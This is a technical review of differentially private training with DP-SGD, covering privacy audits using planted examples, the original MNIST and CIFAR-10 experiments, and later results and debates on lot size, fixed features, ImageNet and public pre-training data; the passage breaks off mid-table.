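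$$\varepsilon_{\text{audit}} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\hat p_0}{\hat p_1}$$

where p̂₀ is a cautious low estimate of p₀ and p̂₁ a cautious high estimate of p₁. The result holds with 99% confidence. Even if the test is right all 1,000 times and k = 1, the estimates are 0.989 and 0.011, so the audit can't report more than 4.54.

The usual way of planting examples relies on very long gradients, so clipping made it ineffective. Even without noise, a standard attack on training with clipping demonstrated an ε of at most 0.11 on Fashion MNIST. Jagielski and colleagues instead placed the planted example along the direction in which the ordinary data vary least, where even a short gradient stands out. On records of customers' purchases, with a proved ε of 4, their attack demonstrated an ε of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for an earlier type of membership test.

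They also varied the starting parameters. The table gives results for a small network on two classes of Fashion MNIST, with C = 1.

| Proved ε | Audit, same start in every run | Audit, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| None (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

The last row covers training without noise, which has no privacy guarantee. With random starting parameters, the audit still measured an ε of only 0.42, so a low result may mean that the attack was poor. The audited ε also changed with the clipping norm, although the proved ε doesn't depend on it.

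Jagielski and colleagues concluded that the accounting had little room left to improve. Earlier refinements had reduced the proved ε by a factor of more than 1,000, and the lower bounds on ε from the group's attacks were usually within a factor of about ten of that reduced value.

### Attackers who see every step

*Adversary Instantiation* (2021), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tested increasingly powerful attackers. The weakest could only query the finished model, and the strongest could see every update, insert gradients and choose the dataset. Their attack with planted examples did about as well as that of Jagielski and colleagues, according to *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022). The strongest attacker nearly reached the proved ε. The accounting is therefore close to exact for the attacker it assumes, and proving a much smaller ε would require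 assuming a weaker attacker.

Earlier audits needed many training runs, and their strongest attack relied on a dataset built for the purpose. Nasr and colleagues removed both requirements in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). Their attacker inserts a chosen gradient of length C and measures each noisy update along its direction. Every step gives a separate reading, so two runs, one with the inserted gradient and one without, are enough to estimate how much a single step reveals. A composition theorem then gives the ε of the whole run. The audit worked on ordinary datasets and exposed bugs that earlier audits had missed.

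### An audit from one run

Auditing by training hundreds of models is impractical if a single model costs millions of dollars to train. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski replaced repeated runs with many planted examples. The auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include each planted example, trains one model and guesses the results, skipping any that are unclear. If training is (ε, 0)-differentially private, the auditor is no more likely to get at least any given number of guesses right than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

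If 75 out of 100 guesses were right, that would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above about 67%, so ε is at least 0.7. Even 100 right answers out of 100 would show only that ε is at least about 3.5. The method saves computation but produces weaker evidence. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tried it with 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images at a proved ε of 10, and the test showed that ε was at least 0.20.

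### The August 2026 study

Modi and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only the final model and can plant training examples but not gradients, which is the kind of attacker most published models face. For each audit, they trained 400 models, half with a planted example, with a proved guarantee of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

Another change to DP-SGD is meant to lower the audited ε. After each epoch, it permanently drops the five examples in each class whose gradients have the largest entries. An example's largest gradient entry depends only on that example and the noisy model, so two adjacent datasets still differ by one example after the filtering, and the proved ε stays at 10. Over 100 epochs, the filter removed 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10, and it lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point in these audits.

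| Planted example | Dataset | Audited ε, plain DP-SGD | Audited ε, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially altered image | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Adversarially altered image | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Direction of least variance | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Direction of least variance | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

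These figures depend on two common shortcuts. The first is to choose the best test and measure its success on the same models, which favours tests that did well by luck. Nasr and colleagues themselves called this "technically not valid" in 2023. The second is to assume that the attacker's error rates follow the curve for a single Gaussian step, which needn't hold when lots are random or the attacker sees only the final model. For a blank image planted in MNIST, the audited ε was 3.71 with both shortcuts. With separate models for choosing the test and no assumed curve, it was between 0.07 and 0.67, depending on how many models were set aside.

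### Two readings of the gap

The gap between the audited values of ε and the proved value of 10 may exist because the worst-case bound is too pessimistic about real attackers. An attacker who sees only the final model has much less information than the proof assumes. Altschuler and Talwar proved in 2022 that, for convex losses on a bounded region, the final model's privacy loss eventually stops growing as training continues. Jagielski and colleagues' results with random starting parameters also fit this explanation, since the proof assumes that the attacker knows those parameters.

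The other possible explanation is that the attacks are still weak. Modi and colleagues cite audits that came close to the proved ε even when the attacker saw only the final model, though those audits used the same shortcuts. The number of models also limits the ε an audit can demonstrate. With 200 models on each side and no assumed curve, the maximum is about 4. Demonstrating an ε of 10 would take roughly 80,000 models on each side, even with an attack that never made a mistake.

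The filter's audit results depend heavily on the attack. Modi and colleagues planted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the groups cancelled out. The filter dropped the first group, which exposed the second. The audited ε for the planted gradients as a group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This attacker could insert gradients and knew the filter's settings, and attempts to reproduce the attack with ordinary planted examples failed. Still, a method that scores 0 on one set of attacks can do worse than plain DP-SGD on another.

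The audited ε may also be low even when some people are at greater risk. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, the audited ε for plain DP-SGD was 1.145 when the planted image came from a minority colour group and 0.043 when it came from the majority.

The strong-attacker audits rule out a third explanation, that the accounting itself is loose. Neither they nor any proof for ordinary deep networks shows how much protection comes from hiding the intermediate steps. Audits are much better at detecting a false privacy claim than at supporting a stronger one. An organisation that publishes only its final model probably leaks less than ε allows, but can't say how much less.

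### How little noise is possible

Ertan and van Dijk argued in January 2026 that DP-SGD can't provide strong worst-case privacy with low noise. They based this on the noise threshold described earlier, which is 1/√(2 ln M) for one shuffled epoch of M lots.

Their attacker takes one noisy reading per lot, in units of C, and decides that the target is in the data if the largest reading exceeds 1. When the target is present, the reading from its lot exceeds 1 half the time. With 10,000 lots and σ below the threshold of 0.23, noise alone produces a reading above 1 in at most 9% of runs. These rates give the 73% success rate reported earlier. Under Poisson sampling, the target enters no lot in 37% of epochs, and the success rate falls to 64%.

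The restriction to one epoch does not weaken the result, because an attacker who sees every update of a longer run can ignore all but the first epoch. Two other premises matter more for real people. The attacker must see every update, which an outsider with only the final model doesn't. The target's gradient must also reach the clipping norm C. An example that the model already fits well has a shorter gradient, and if its length is a tenth of C, the noise is ten times as large relative to it. Both premises are justified because differential privacy covers the worst case, but they don't describe a typical record. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limitation to the assumed attacker, not the algorithm.

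The threshold is also far below the noise that private training normally uses. With 100 lots per epoch, as in the 2016 MNIST experiments, it is 0.33, while Abadi and colleagues used noise levels of 2, 4 and 10. Exceeding the threshold is not enough for privacy. On CIFAR-10 with lots of 128, the threshold is 0.29, and at this noise level ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25, according to an accountant for shuffled training.

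To show that even this much noise lowers accuracy, Ertan and van Dijk trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.29. After 25 epochs its accuracy was 43.4%, compared with 82.2% without clipping or noise. But they had tuned most of the training settings without noise and kept them for the private runs, which probably made the drop larger. The small lots also lowered accuracy, because the noise on the average gradient is proportional to σ/L. A lot of 4,096 with σ = 3 has only a third as much noise per coordinate as a lot of 128 with σ = 0.29. Low noise and worst-case privacy are incompatible if "low" refers to σ, but accuracy depends on the noise that remains after averaging, which a developer with enough data and computing power can reduce by using larger lots.

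## The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on two sets of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with δ set to 10⁻⁵ for both.

### The digit classifier

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 × 28 grid of grey pixels. The classifier reduces an image's 784 pixel values to 60 numbers, which feed a hidden layer of 1,000 rectified linear units. These units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A softmax layer turns ten scores into probabilities for the ten digits. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct digit. Trained without clipping or noise, in lots of 600 images, this network reached 98.3% accuracy in about 100 epochs.

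The private version has the same architecture and lot size. It clips each layer's gradient to a length of 4. The learning rate falls linearly from 0.1 to 0.052 over the first 10 epochs and then stays constant. The published version of the paper gives three noise levels, each with a noise multiplier σ for the network and a separate one, σₚ, for the step that reduces the pixels:

| σ | σₚ | ε | Test accuracy |
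|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 95% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 97% |

At ε = 8, accuracy is only 1.3 percentage points lower than without privacy, but the number of errors on the 10,000 test images nearly doubles, from 170 to 300. At ε = 0.5, there are about six times as many errors as without privacy.

The paper describes the 97% as "training accuracy" in its conclusion but as test accuracy in its results section. The slip matters little because training and test accuracy were almost equal in private training.

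According to the slides for Abadi and colleagues' talk, the convex model of Wu and colleagues reached about 80% accuracy at ε = 2. DP-SGD reached 95% at the same ε, with about a quarter as many errors.

Accuracy depended much more on ε than on δ. With δ = 0.01, the network reached 90% accuracy at ε = 0.25. But that δ is 600 times 1/N, which is too large for a meaningful guarantee.

### The private projection

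Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. Keeping only an image's coordinates along the 60 strongest directions discards most of the pixels' redundancy. But the directions come from the training images, so they can leak information too. Abadi and colleagues therefore computed them privately:

1. Take a random sample of the training images and scale each one, as a vector of 784 numbers, to length 1.
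2. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix A and compute AᵀA, which has 784 rows and 784 columns.
3. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σₚ to the entries of AᵀA.
4. Find the 60 strongest directions of the noisy matrix and project every image onto them.

Adding an image with vector a to the sample adds the matrix aaᵀ to AᵀA. The squared entries of aaᵀ sum to ‖a‖⁴ = 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the third step is a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σₚ. The noisy directions are therefore differentially private. Training can treat them as fixed, so each image's gradient still depends on no other image.

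The projection uses part of the privacy budget. If the sample contained every training image, the projection's log moment at σₚ = 7 would be λ(λ + 1)/98, or about 0.0102 λ(λ + 1). The log moment of a hundred epochs of training at σ = 4 and q = 0.01 is about 0.0322 λ(λ + 1), so the projection would use as much of the budget as 32 epochs. A smaller random sample uses less, but the noise then distorts the directions more.

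When the sample includes all the images, the noise does little harm to the strongest directions, though the weakest of the 60 may be partly noise. The diagonal of AᵀA sums to 60,000, while noise with σₚ = 7 can add at most about 2 × 7 × √784 = 392 along any one direction.

### How many epochs fit in the budget

Abadi and colleagues note that a fixed privacy budget allows N/L epochs of training. This follows from Theorem 1. With ε, δ and σ fixed, its condition on σ becomes a limit on q²T:

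$$q^2T \le k$$

where k is a constant that depends on ε, δ and σ. One epoch takes N/L = 1/q steps, so E epochs take T = E/q steps and q²T equals qE. The limit is therefore

$$E \le \frac{k}{q} = k\,\frac{N}{L}$$

Halving the lot size doubles the number of epochs and quadruples the number of steps. For σ = 4 and k = 1, the original accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26 at every lot size in this table:

| Lot size | Epochs | Steps | Noise per coordinate of the average, at C = 4 |
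|---|---|---|---|
| 245 | 245 | 60,000 | 0.065 |
| 600 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.027 |
| 2,400 | 25 | 625 | 0.007 |

At ε = 2, k is about 2.5, so lots of 600 allow about 250 epochs if each gradient is clipped once over the whole network. If the two layers are instead clipped separately at 4, each with its own noise of standard deviation 16, the combined sensitivity is 5.7 and the effective noise multiplier falls from 4 to 2.8. The privacy budget then lasts about 120 epochs, or fewer, because the projection also uses some of it. Anyone repeating the experiment has to count both layers, as Abadi and colleagues' accountant was designed to do.

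### Changing one setting at a time

To find out which settings matter, they varied one at a time and kept the others at reference values. These were 60 projection dimensions, 1,000 hidden units, lots of 600, C = 4, the learning-rate schedule above, σ = 4 and σₚ = 7. Each run stopped when another step would have exceeded ε = 2.

Accuracy changed little with the number of dimensions in the PCA projection and was highest at 60. Leaving out the projection lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points and made training almost ten times slower, roughly in line with the growth of the network from 71,000 to 795,000 parameters. Projecting onto random directions, which uses no privacy budget, gave about 92.5% accuracy. One hidden layer with PCA worked better than two hidden layers, although the extra layer could in principle learn the same reduction.

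**Hidden units.** Widening the hidden layer did not reduce accuracy. Abadi and colleagues had thought it might, because more units would raise the gradient's sensitivity and require more noise, but clipping keeps the sensitivity at C whatever the width. They suggested that larger networks may tolerate noise better, and found a wide layer most useful when the privacy budget allowed few epochs. *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning* (2019) also found no loss of accuracy with 200 to 1,600 units, using a schedule that reduced the noise during training.

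**Lot size** had a large effect, and the best value was roughly √N, or 245 for MNIST. Small lots allow more epochs, and large lots reduce the noise in each update. Gradients that share a direction add up in proportion to the number of steps T, while the noise grows only with √T, so their ratio is proportional to L√T, where L is the lot size. A fixed privacy budget keeps L√T constant, so by this argument the lot size should not matter. The optimum near √N must therefore come from a factor not included in this argument.

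Larger lots might have done better with a higher learning rate, but the learning rate stayed the same while the lot size varied. Increasing the lot size from 600 to 2,400 leaves a sixteenth as many steps before the privacy budget runs out, so at the same learning rate the parameters can move only about a sixteenth as far. Abadi and colleagues didn't follow the √N rule themselves. They used lots of 600 on MNIST and at least 2,000 on CIFAR-10, where √N is 224. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* later favoured much larger batches, up to the whole dataset.

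**Learning rate.** Accuracy was stable for rates between 0.01 and 0.07, peaked at 0.05, and fell sharply when the rate was much too high. Ordinary training usually lowers the rate to a very small value as the model approaches a minimum. Abadi and colleagues saw no need for this, because private training never gets close enough to a minimum for tiny steps to help. They found a small benefit from starting with a high rate and lowering it to a constant value within a few epochs.

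**Clipping norm.** Abadi and colleagues varied C as well. They recommend the median rule described earlier.

**Noise level.** The choice of σ also had a large effect. With a higher σ, each step uses less of the privacy budget, so training can run longer. With lots of 600, ε = 2 and a single clip, the budget lasts about 55 epochs at σ = 2, 250 at σ = 4 and 1,000 at σ = 8. Again, the extra noise and the extra steps largely offset each other, so the best σ depends on how many steps the network needs at the chosen learning rate.

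They also tried reducing the noise as training progressed, without a significant gain. In the 2019 replication, under one fixed privacy budget, constant noise of σ = 8 for 100 epochs gave a test accuracy of 91.9%, and five schedules with falling noise gave 92.9% to 93.2%. But those schedules also ended sooner, after 31 to 71 epochs. Constant noise over equally short training, which allowed less noise per step, gave 92.5% to 92.9%. Much of the gain therefore came from stopping earlier, and the falling noise itself added only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

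### Why training and test accuracy stayed close

In ordinary training, accuracy on the training images rises above accuracy on new images as the epochs go by, which is a sign of overfitting. In Abadi and colleagues' private runs, the two accuracies stayed close. In the replication, the private network with σ = 8 scored 91.8% on the training images and 91.9% on the test images, compared with 97.8% and 97.0% without privacy.

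Abadi and colleagues give a theoretical explanation. Differential privacy is a form of stability, meaning that the output changes little when one input changes, and *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states that "stable algorithms cannot overfit."

The argument can be made exact for error rates. Suppose that a network trained on a dataset misclassifies a randomly chosen training image x with probability t. Now replace x with a fresh image and train again. To the new network x is an unseen image, so it misclassifies x with probability r, the test error. Replacing an image amounts to removing one and adding another, which costs at most 2ε. Ignoring δ, this gives

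$$r \le e^{2\varepsilon}\,t$$

At ε = 0.5, a test error of 10% therefore implies a training error of at least 3.7%. The guarantee allows a gap of up to 6.3 points, far more than the experiments found. At ε = 8 the factor is about nine million, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

More general theory has the same difficulty. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), ε-differential privacy by itself implies good performance on new data only if ε shrinks as the dataset grows. In *From Privacy to Generalization*, Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) studied a measure of how much a trained model depends on its training set. They proved that an (ε, δ) guarantee alone gives no finite bound on this measure if the bound's allowed failure probability is below nδ, where n is the number of examples. For MNIST with δ = 10⁻⁵, nδ is 0.6, so any finite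 bound based only on the published ε and δ must allow a failure probability of at least 0.6. They obtained tighter bounds by directly analysing the noise of a one-pass version of DP-SGD.

With C = 4 and lots of 600, one image can change the average gradient by at most 0.0067, while at σ = 4 the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.027. A feature that appears in thousands of images pushes the parameters the same way in every lot and overcomes the noise. The noise mostly obscures details peculiar to a single image, so the network learns little that applies only to its training set.

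The same noise also keeps the network from fitting the shared features perfectly, so a small gap between training and test error is partly a sign of underfitting. In *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026), DP-SGD roughly halved this gap while test error stayed similar, but heavier noise raised both errors significantly.

### The CIFAR-10 classifier

CIFAR-10, which also has 10,000 test images, is harder than MNIST because its images are photographs. Abadi and colleagues used a network from a TensorFlow tutorial, with two convolutional layers of 64 filters each, two fully connected layers of 384 units each and a softmax layer. The convolutional layers reduce each image to 2,304 numbers. When all its layers were trained without privacy, the network reached about 86% accuracy in 500 epochs, while the best networks of the time reached about 96.5%.

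In each training epoch, the program cut a new random 24 × 24 patch from every 32 × 32 image, randomly flipped it left to right, and randomly varied its brightness and contrast. These changes do not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each altered image comes from a single example and the program clips its gradient as usual.

As described earlier, the convolutional weights came from training on CIFAR-100 and stayed fixed. Retraining only the fully connected layers on CIFAR-10 without privacy, for about 250 epochs with batches of 120, gave about 80%. That is the fair baseline for the private runs, which used σ = 6 and C = 3:

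| ε | Lot size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 70% |
| 8 | 4,000 | 73% |

Privacy therefore lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 percentage points at ε = 8, compared with 1.3 on MNIST. Freezing the convolutions had already lowered it by 6, so the private network was 13 points less accurate than the same network trained in full without privacy. At the slower speed reported earlier, a 100-epoch run takes five hours instead of just over one.

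The large lots were necessary to limit the noise. The fully connected layers have about 1.04 million parameters, so with a single clipping bound of 3 and lots of 600, the noise in each update would have had a length of about 30. Lots of 4,000 reduce it to 4.6. The larger sampling rates, 0.04 and 0.08, are too high for the published moment bound, which requires q below 1/(16σ), or about 0.01. The values of ε therefore come from numerical integration of the moments.

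*An Adaptive and Fast Convergent Approach to Differentially Private Deep Learning* (2019), which reran the experiment as a baseline, used the clipping norm of 3 only for the fully connected layers and set it to 6 for the softmax layer. These norms match the two-to-one ratio of gradient lengths that Abadi and colleagues had found.

### Repeating the experiments

That rerun also recorded the privacy loss ε at which DP-SGD reached given accuracies, with δ = 10⁻⁴ and one noise level for each dataset. On MNIST, it reached 95% at ε = 1.96, close to the original result, and 96% at ε = 5.48. On CIFAR-10, it reached 70% at ε = 4.75 and 71% at ε = 8.36, while Abadi and colleagues had reached 73% at ε = 8 with a stricter δ. The shortfall may reflect less tuning, since the rerun served as the baseline for a rival method and did not adjust the noise to each target. It still suggests that the 73% result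 depends on careful settings.

Anyone repeating the experiments also has to account for the shuffled lots discussed earlier. For 400 epochs at σ = 6 and q = 0.01, *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning* gives ε = 21.5 for shuffled lots, compared with 1.67 from the moments accountant. The 21.5 is only an upper limit, because the calculation ignores the randomness of shuffling and would hold even if the order never changed. The gap estimated earlier for 100 lots per epoch was modest, so the true ε is probably much closer to 1.67. Even so, the accuracies above correspond to somewhat larger values of ε than the 2016 paper reports.

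The *differentially private sgd* example in Optax, an optimisation library for JAX, trains on MNIST with batches of 256. With σ = 1.3, C = 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.25, it reaches about 95% accuracy in 15 epochs. With σ = 0.7, it reaches about 97% in 45 epochs. The first run has an ε of about 1.2 under Poisson sampling, as computed by the moments accountant.

### What two small benchmarks could show

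The experiments showed that multi-layer networks can learn useful classifiers with a single-digit ε. They provide much less evidence about how much accuracy is lost to privacy on harder problems. The talk slides call the two datasets the "Fruit Flies of Machine Learning", and MNIST is especially easy. A linear classifier without privacy reaches about 92% accuracy on it, more than the private network reached at ε = 0.5. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) trained a convolutional network with clipping and noise on only 3,000 of the digits and averaged more than 97%. Differences of a few points on such data can't predict results on text or on tasks with thousands of classes.

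The CIFAR-10 result also depends on a favourable choice of public data. CIFAR-100 has different images and classes, but its photographs are the same size and show similar subjects, so convolutional layers trained on it transfer unusually well to CIFAR-10. The privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images. An organisation with medical scans might have no public data that similar to its own, in which case 73% accuracy would be too optimistic an estimate.

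Another weakness is that the reported ε covers only a single run, although Abadi and colleagues tried up to a hundred hyperparameter settings. They calculated that a private search could try 6,700 settings with ε = 4 for the validation set, but they did not run this search, which is the impractical procedure described earlier.

Choosing among many settings can also inflate the accuracy itself if the choice is based on the test images. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.17 points for an accuracy near 97% and 0.44 points for one near 73%. The best of a hundred equally good settings would look better than it is by at most about 0.4 points on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. That is too little to explain the main results, but it is as large as some of the differences between neighbouring settings in the tests that varied one parameter at a time.

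The small size of these benchmarks probably made private training look worse than it is. For a given q, σ and number of epochs, ε doesn't depend on the dataset size N, but the noise in the average gradient is inversely proportional to N. With 6 million digits instead of 60,000, the settings of the middle MNIST run would give lots of 60,000 and a hundredth of the noise. Abadi and colleagues therefore expected accuracy to improve on larger datasets.

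## What later work kept and changed

In 2025 Google trained a language model with a billion parameters using the same clipping and noise that Abadi and colleagues had applied to a network with 71,010 parameters. Most of the rest of the training setup has changed since 2016, including the features a network starts from, the lot size and the choice of public data.

### Features that need no training

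The 2016 networks relied on a private projection of the MNIST images and on convolutions trained on public photographs. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh tried features that need no training data. Their scattering network, or ScatterNet, applies two rounds of fixed wavelet filters, which respond to edges at eight angles. The filters are the same for every dataset, so they use none of the privacy budget.

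ScatterNet turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 243 × 8 × 8 = 15,552 features. A linear classifier on these features has about 155,500 parameters and reached 67.0% accuracy at ε = 3 when trained with DP-SGD. The best earlier private network trained on raw pixels reached 66.2% at ε = 7.53. A small convolutional network on the same ScatterNet features reached 69.3% at ε = 3. On MNIST, the linear classifier reached 98.5% at ε = 2, compared with 95% in 2016.

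Tramèr and Boneh attribute the gain to faster training at low learning rates. When the rate is low enough, training makes similar progress with or without the noise, and the fixed features speed it up. The fixed features also limit accuracy, since the linear classifier reaches only 71.1% even without privacy. A network that learns its own features can do better, but in experiments with 500,000 extra labelled images, private training from pixels needed about ten times as much data to overtake the fixed features.

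### A standard network with very large lots

The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and many researchers had concluded that private training suits small networks. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, tested that belief at DeepMind with a standard 40-layer image classifier, a Wide-ResNet with roughly 9 million parameters. They held ε at 8 and added one technique at a time, measuring accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that they had set aside:

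| Technique added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (lots of 256, no batch normalisation) | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Lots of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaged parameters | 79.7% |

Group normalisation replaces batch normalisation, which DP-SGD can't use because it makes each example's gradient depend on the other examples in the batch. Group normalisation splits the values the network computes for one image into groups and rescales each group by its own mean and spread, so each image still has its own gradient. Weight standardisation similarly rescales the weights of the convolutional filters.

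Abadi and colleagues trained on one altered version of each image per epoch, such as a random crop or a mirror image. De and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy in private training, probably because it makes the gradients more variable. They instead computed the gradients of 16 versions of each image, averaged them and clipped the average. Each image still adds a vector of length at most C to the sum, so the privacy loss doesn't change. Clipping the 16 gradients separately would have let one image add a vector of length up to 16C.

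Averaging the parameters also adds no privacy loss. The accountant already covers the release of every intermediate model, so a program can publish a running average of these models instead of the last one. Some of the noise in the individual models cancels in the average.

For the final test they used lots of 16,384, about a third of the training set, and 32 copies of each image, so every step computed gradients for about 524,000 images. The table compares the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10 with earlier ones, all at δ = 10⁻⁵:

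| ε | 2016, with public CIFAR-100 | ScatterNet, no public data | Wide-ResNet, no public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 67% | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| 3 | – | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 70% | – | 73.5% |
| 8 | 73% | – | 81.4% |

At ε = 2 or below, the fixed features still gave higher accuracy. At ε = 8, the Wide-ResNet was eight points more accurate than the 2016 network, without using public images. But the gap between private and non-private accuracy did not shrink. It was about 14 points for the Wide-ResNet, which reaches more than 95% without privacy, and 13 points for the 2016 network. Like Abadi and colleagues, De and colleagues did not include the privacy loss from tuning in their ε.

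### Why the advice on lot size and network size changed

The 2016 advice to use a lot size of about √N came from tests at a fixed learning rate, which put large lots at a disadvantage. Tramèr and Boneh raised the learning rate in proportion to the lot size and found that a range of lot sizes worked about equally well. De and colleagues later found that accuracy kept rising as the lot size increased from 256 to 16,384.

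The accounting explains most of this. As shown earlier, the lot size would hardly matter if σ had to grow with √L to keep ε fixed, but at low noise levels σ can grow more slowly. With a fixed number of epochs and a learning rate proportional to L, the noise that builds up over a run is proportional to σ/√L. The central-limit formula for the moments gives these values for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images at ε = 8:

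| Lot size | σ | Accumulated noise, relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| 1,024 | 1.08 | 1.23 |
| 4,096 | 1.85 | 1.06 |
| 16,384 | 3.51 | 1.00 |

Increasing the lot size from 256 to 4,096 removes over a third of the noise, and going further removes very little. The formula understates the privacy loss at low σ, so the true gain from enlarging small lots is somewhat larger. De and colleagues found that the best learning rate stops growing once lots are large, so runs with very large lots need more epochs and therefore more computing time.

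The advice on network size was based on the length of the noise vector, which is a misleading measure of the harm the noise does, as explained earlier. In De and colleagues' tests, a 40-layer network beat a 16-layer one at every ε from 2 upwards and lost to it by 0.4 points at ε = 1. Greater depth therefore helps when the privacy budget is loose enough for the deeper network to use its extra capacity.

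### Image results since 2022

Progress on CIFAR-10 without public data has nearly stopped. Shortly after De and colleagues published their recipe, Klause and colleagues added another normalisation layer to it and reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8. Three years later, that was still the highest such figure in the table of leading results in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025).

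Bao and Bindschaedler also re-ran 11 methods whose developers had reported record results. All 11 matched their published figures in the original setting, but only 7 kept their full improvement on other datasets or networks. Many developers had reported a single run or tested a narrow set of tasks. Private training adds random noise of its own, so a lucky run can make a method look better than it is. Bao and Bindschaedler therefore recommend testing differences between methods over repeated runs.

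Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report accuracies of 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4. These are well above the earlier record but not directly comparable with it, because the method protects only the images and treats the labels as public, a weaker goal than DP-SGD's. The method replaces the network's output probabilities with a random draw centred near them and computes the loss from the draw, instead of clipping gradients.

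The described method also has a gap in its privacy argument. Back-propagation uses the image a second time, since a layer's gradient is the outer product of its input h and its error e. The random draw changes e but not h. In a one-layer classifier, h is the image itself, so an update from one image would reveal that image up to a scale factor. Post-processing protects only calculations that don't use the data again, so a guarantee for the noisy probabilities doesn't by itself extend to the trained parameters. The method's accuracies therefore aren't comparable with those of DP-SGD.

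ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test. De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy from scratch at ε = 8, up from a previous best of 6.9% at ε = 13.2. A 2023 method raised this to 39.2%. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) came close with 38.1%, using 8 GPUs for 8.5 days, while De and colleagues had used 32 for four days. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76% without privacy, so private training still greatly reduces accuracy.

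Their work also changes the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice outside private training, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its past gradients. In DP-SGD that size is mostly noise of the same scale in every coordinate, so Adam takes nearly uniform steps. DP-MicroAdam updates only the largest 1% or so of the noisy coordinates at each step and carries the rest forward, so real gradients accumulate while noise tends to cancel. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 it reached 71.4%, against 71.0% for plain DP-SGD in the same tests. Both are about eight points below what De and colleagues obtained with the same 16-layer network, so the training recipe matters more here than the optimiser.

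### The dispute over public data

Pre-training on public data gives much higher accuracy. De and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without privacy, then fine-tuned it (continued training it) on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, reaching 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1. For ImageNet itself, they pre-trained on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of 4 billion labelled images, and reached 86.7% at ε = 8, compared with 88.5% for the same network fine-tuned without privacy.

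In a position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to pre-training on public web data before private fine-tuning. They argued that data on the web aren't public in the sense that matters for privacy, because people post things for one audience, and others post about them without asking. A model pre-trained on such data can repeat them, and private fine-tuning doesn't remove what the model has already memorised. If a company calls the resulting model private, that description applies only to the fine-tuning data. They also warned that the largest pre-trained models don't fit on personal devices, so people would have to send their private data to someone else's server to use them.

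Their other main objection is to the benchmarks. CIFAR-10 shows cats, ships and lorries, which are abundant in ImageNet and on the web. A network pre-trained on millions of similar photographs hardly needs the private ones, so a high score is little evidence that the method would work on hospital scans that resemble nothing in the public collection. To address this, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, proposed in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) that results be reported separately for each public dataset, always with the score of a pre-trained model that uses no private images. That model has ε = 0, and a private model that doesn't beat it has gained nothing from the private data.

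They report that one such model, trained on images and captions from the web, scored 99.75% on CIFAR-10. They call this accuracy, but it may be the area under the curve (AUC), because their tables list similar figures alongside accuracies near 94.5%. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The same model had an AUC of 59.1% on a dataset of chest X-rays and 50.7% on one of retina photographs.

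Training on the medical images told a more mixed story. These are AUCs for the retinal photographs, where the task is to grade eye disease caused by diabetes:

| Public data and model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
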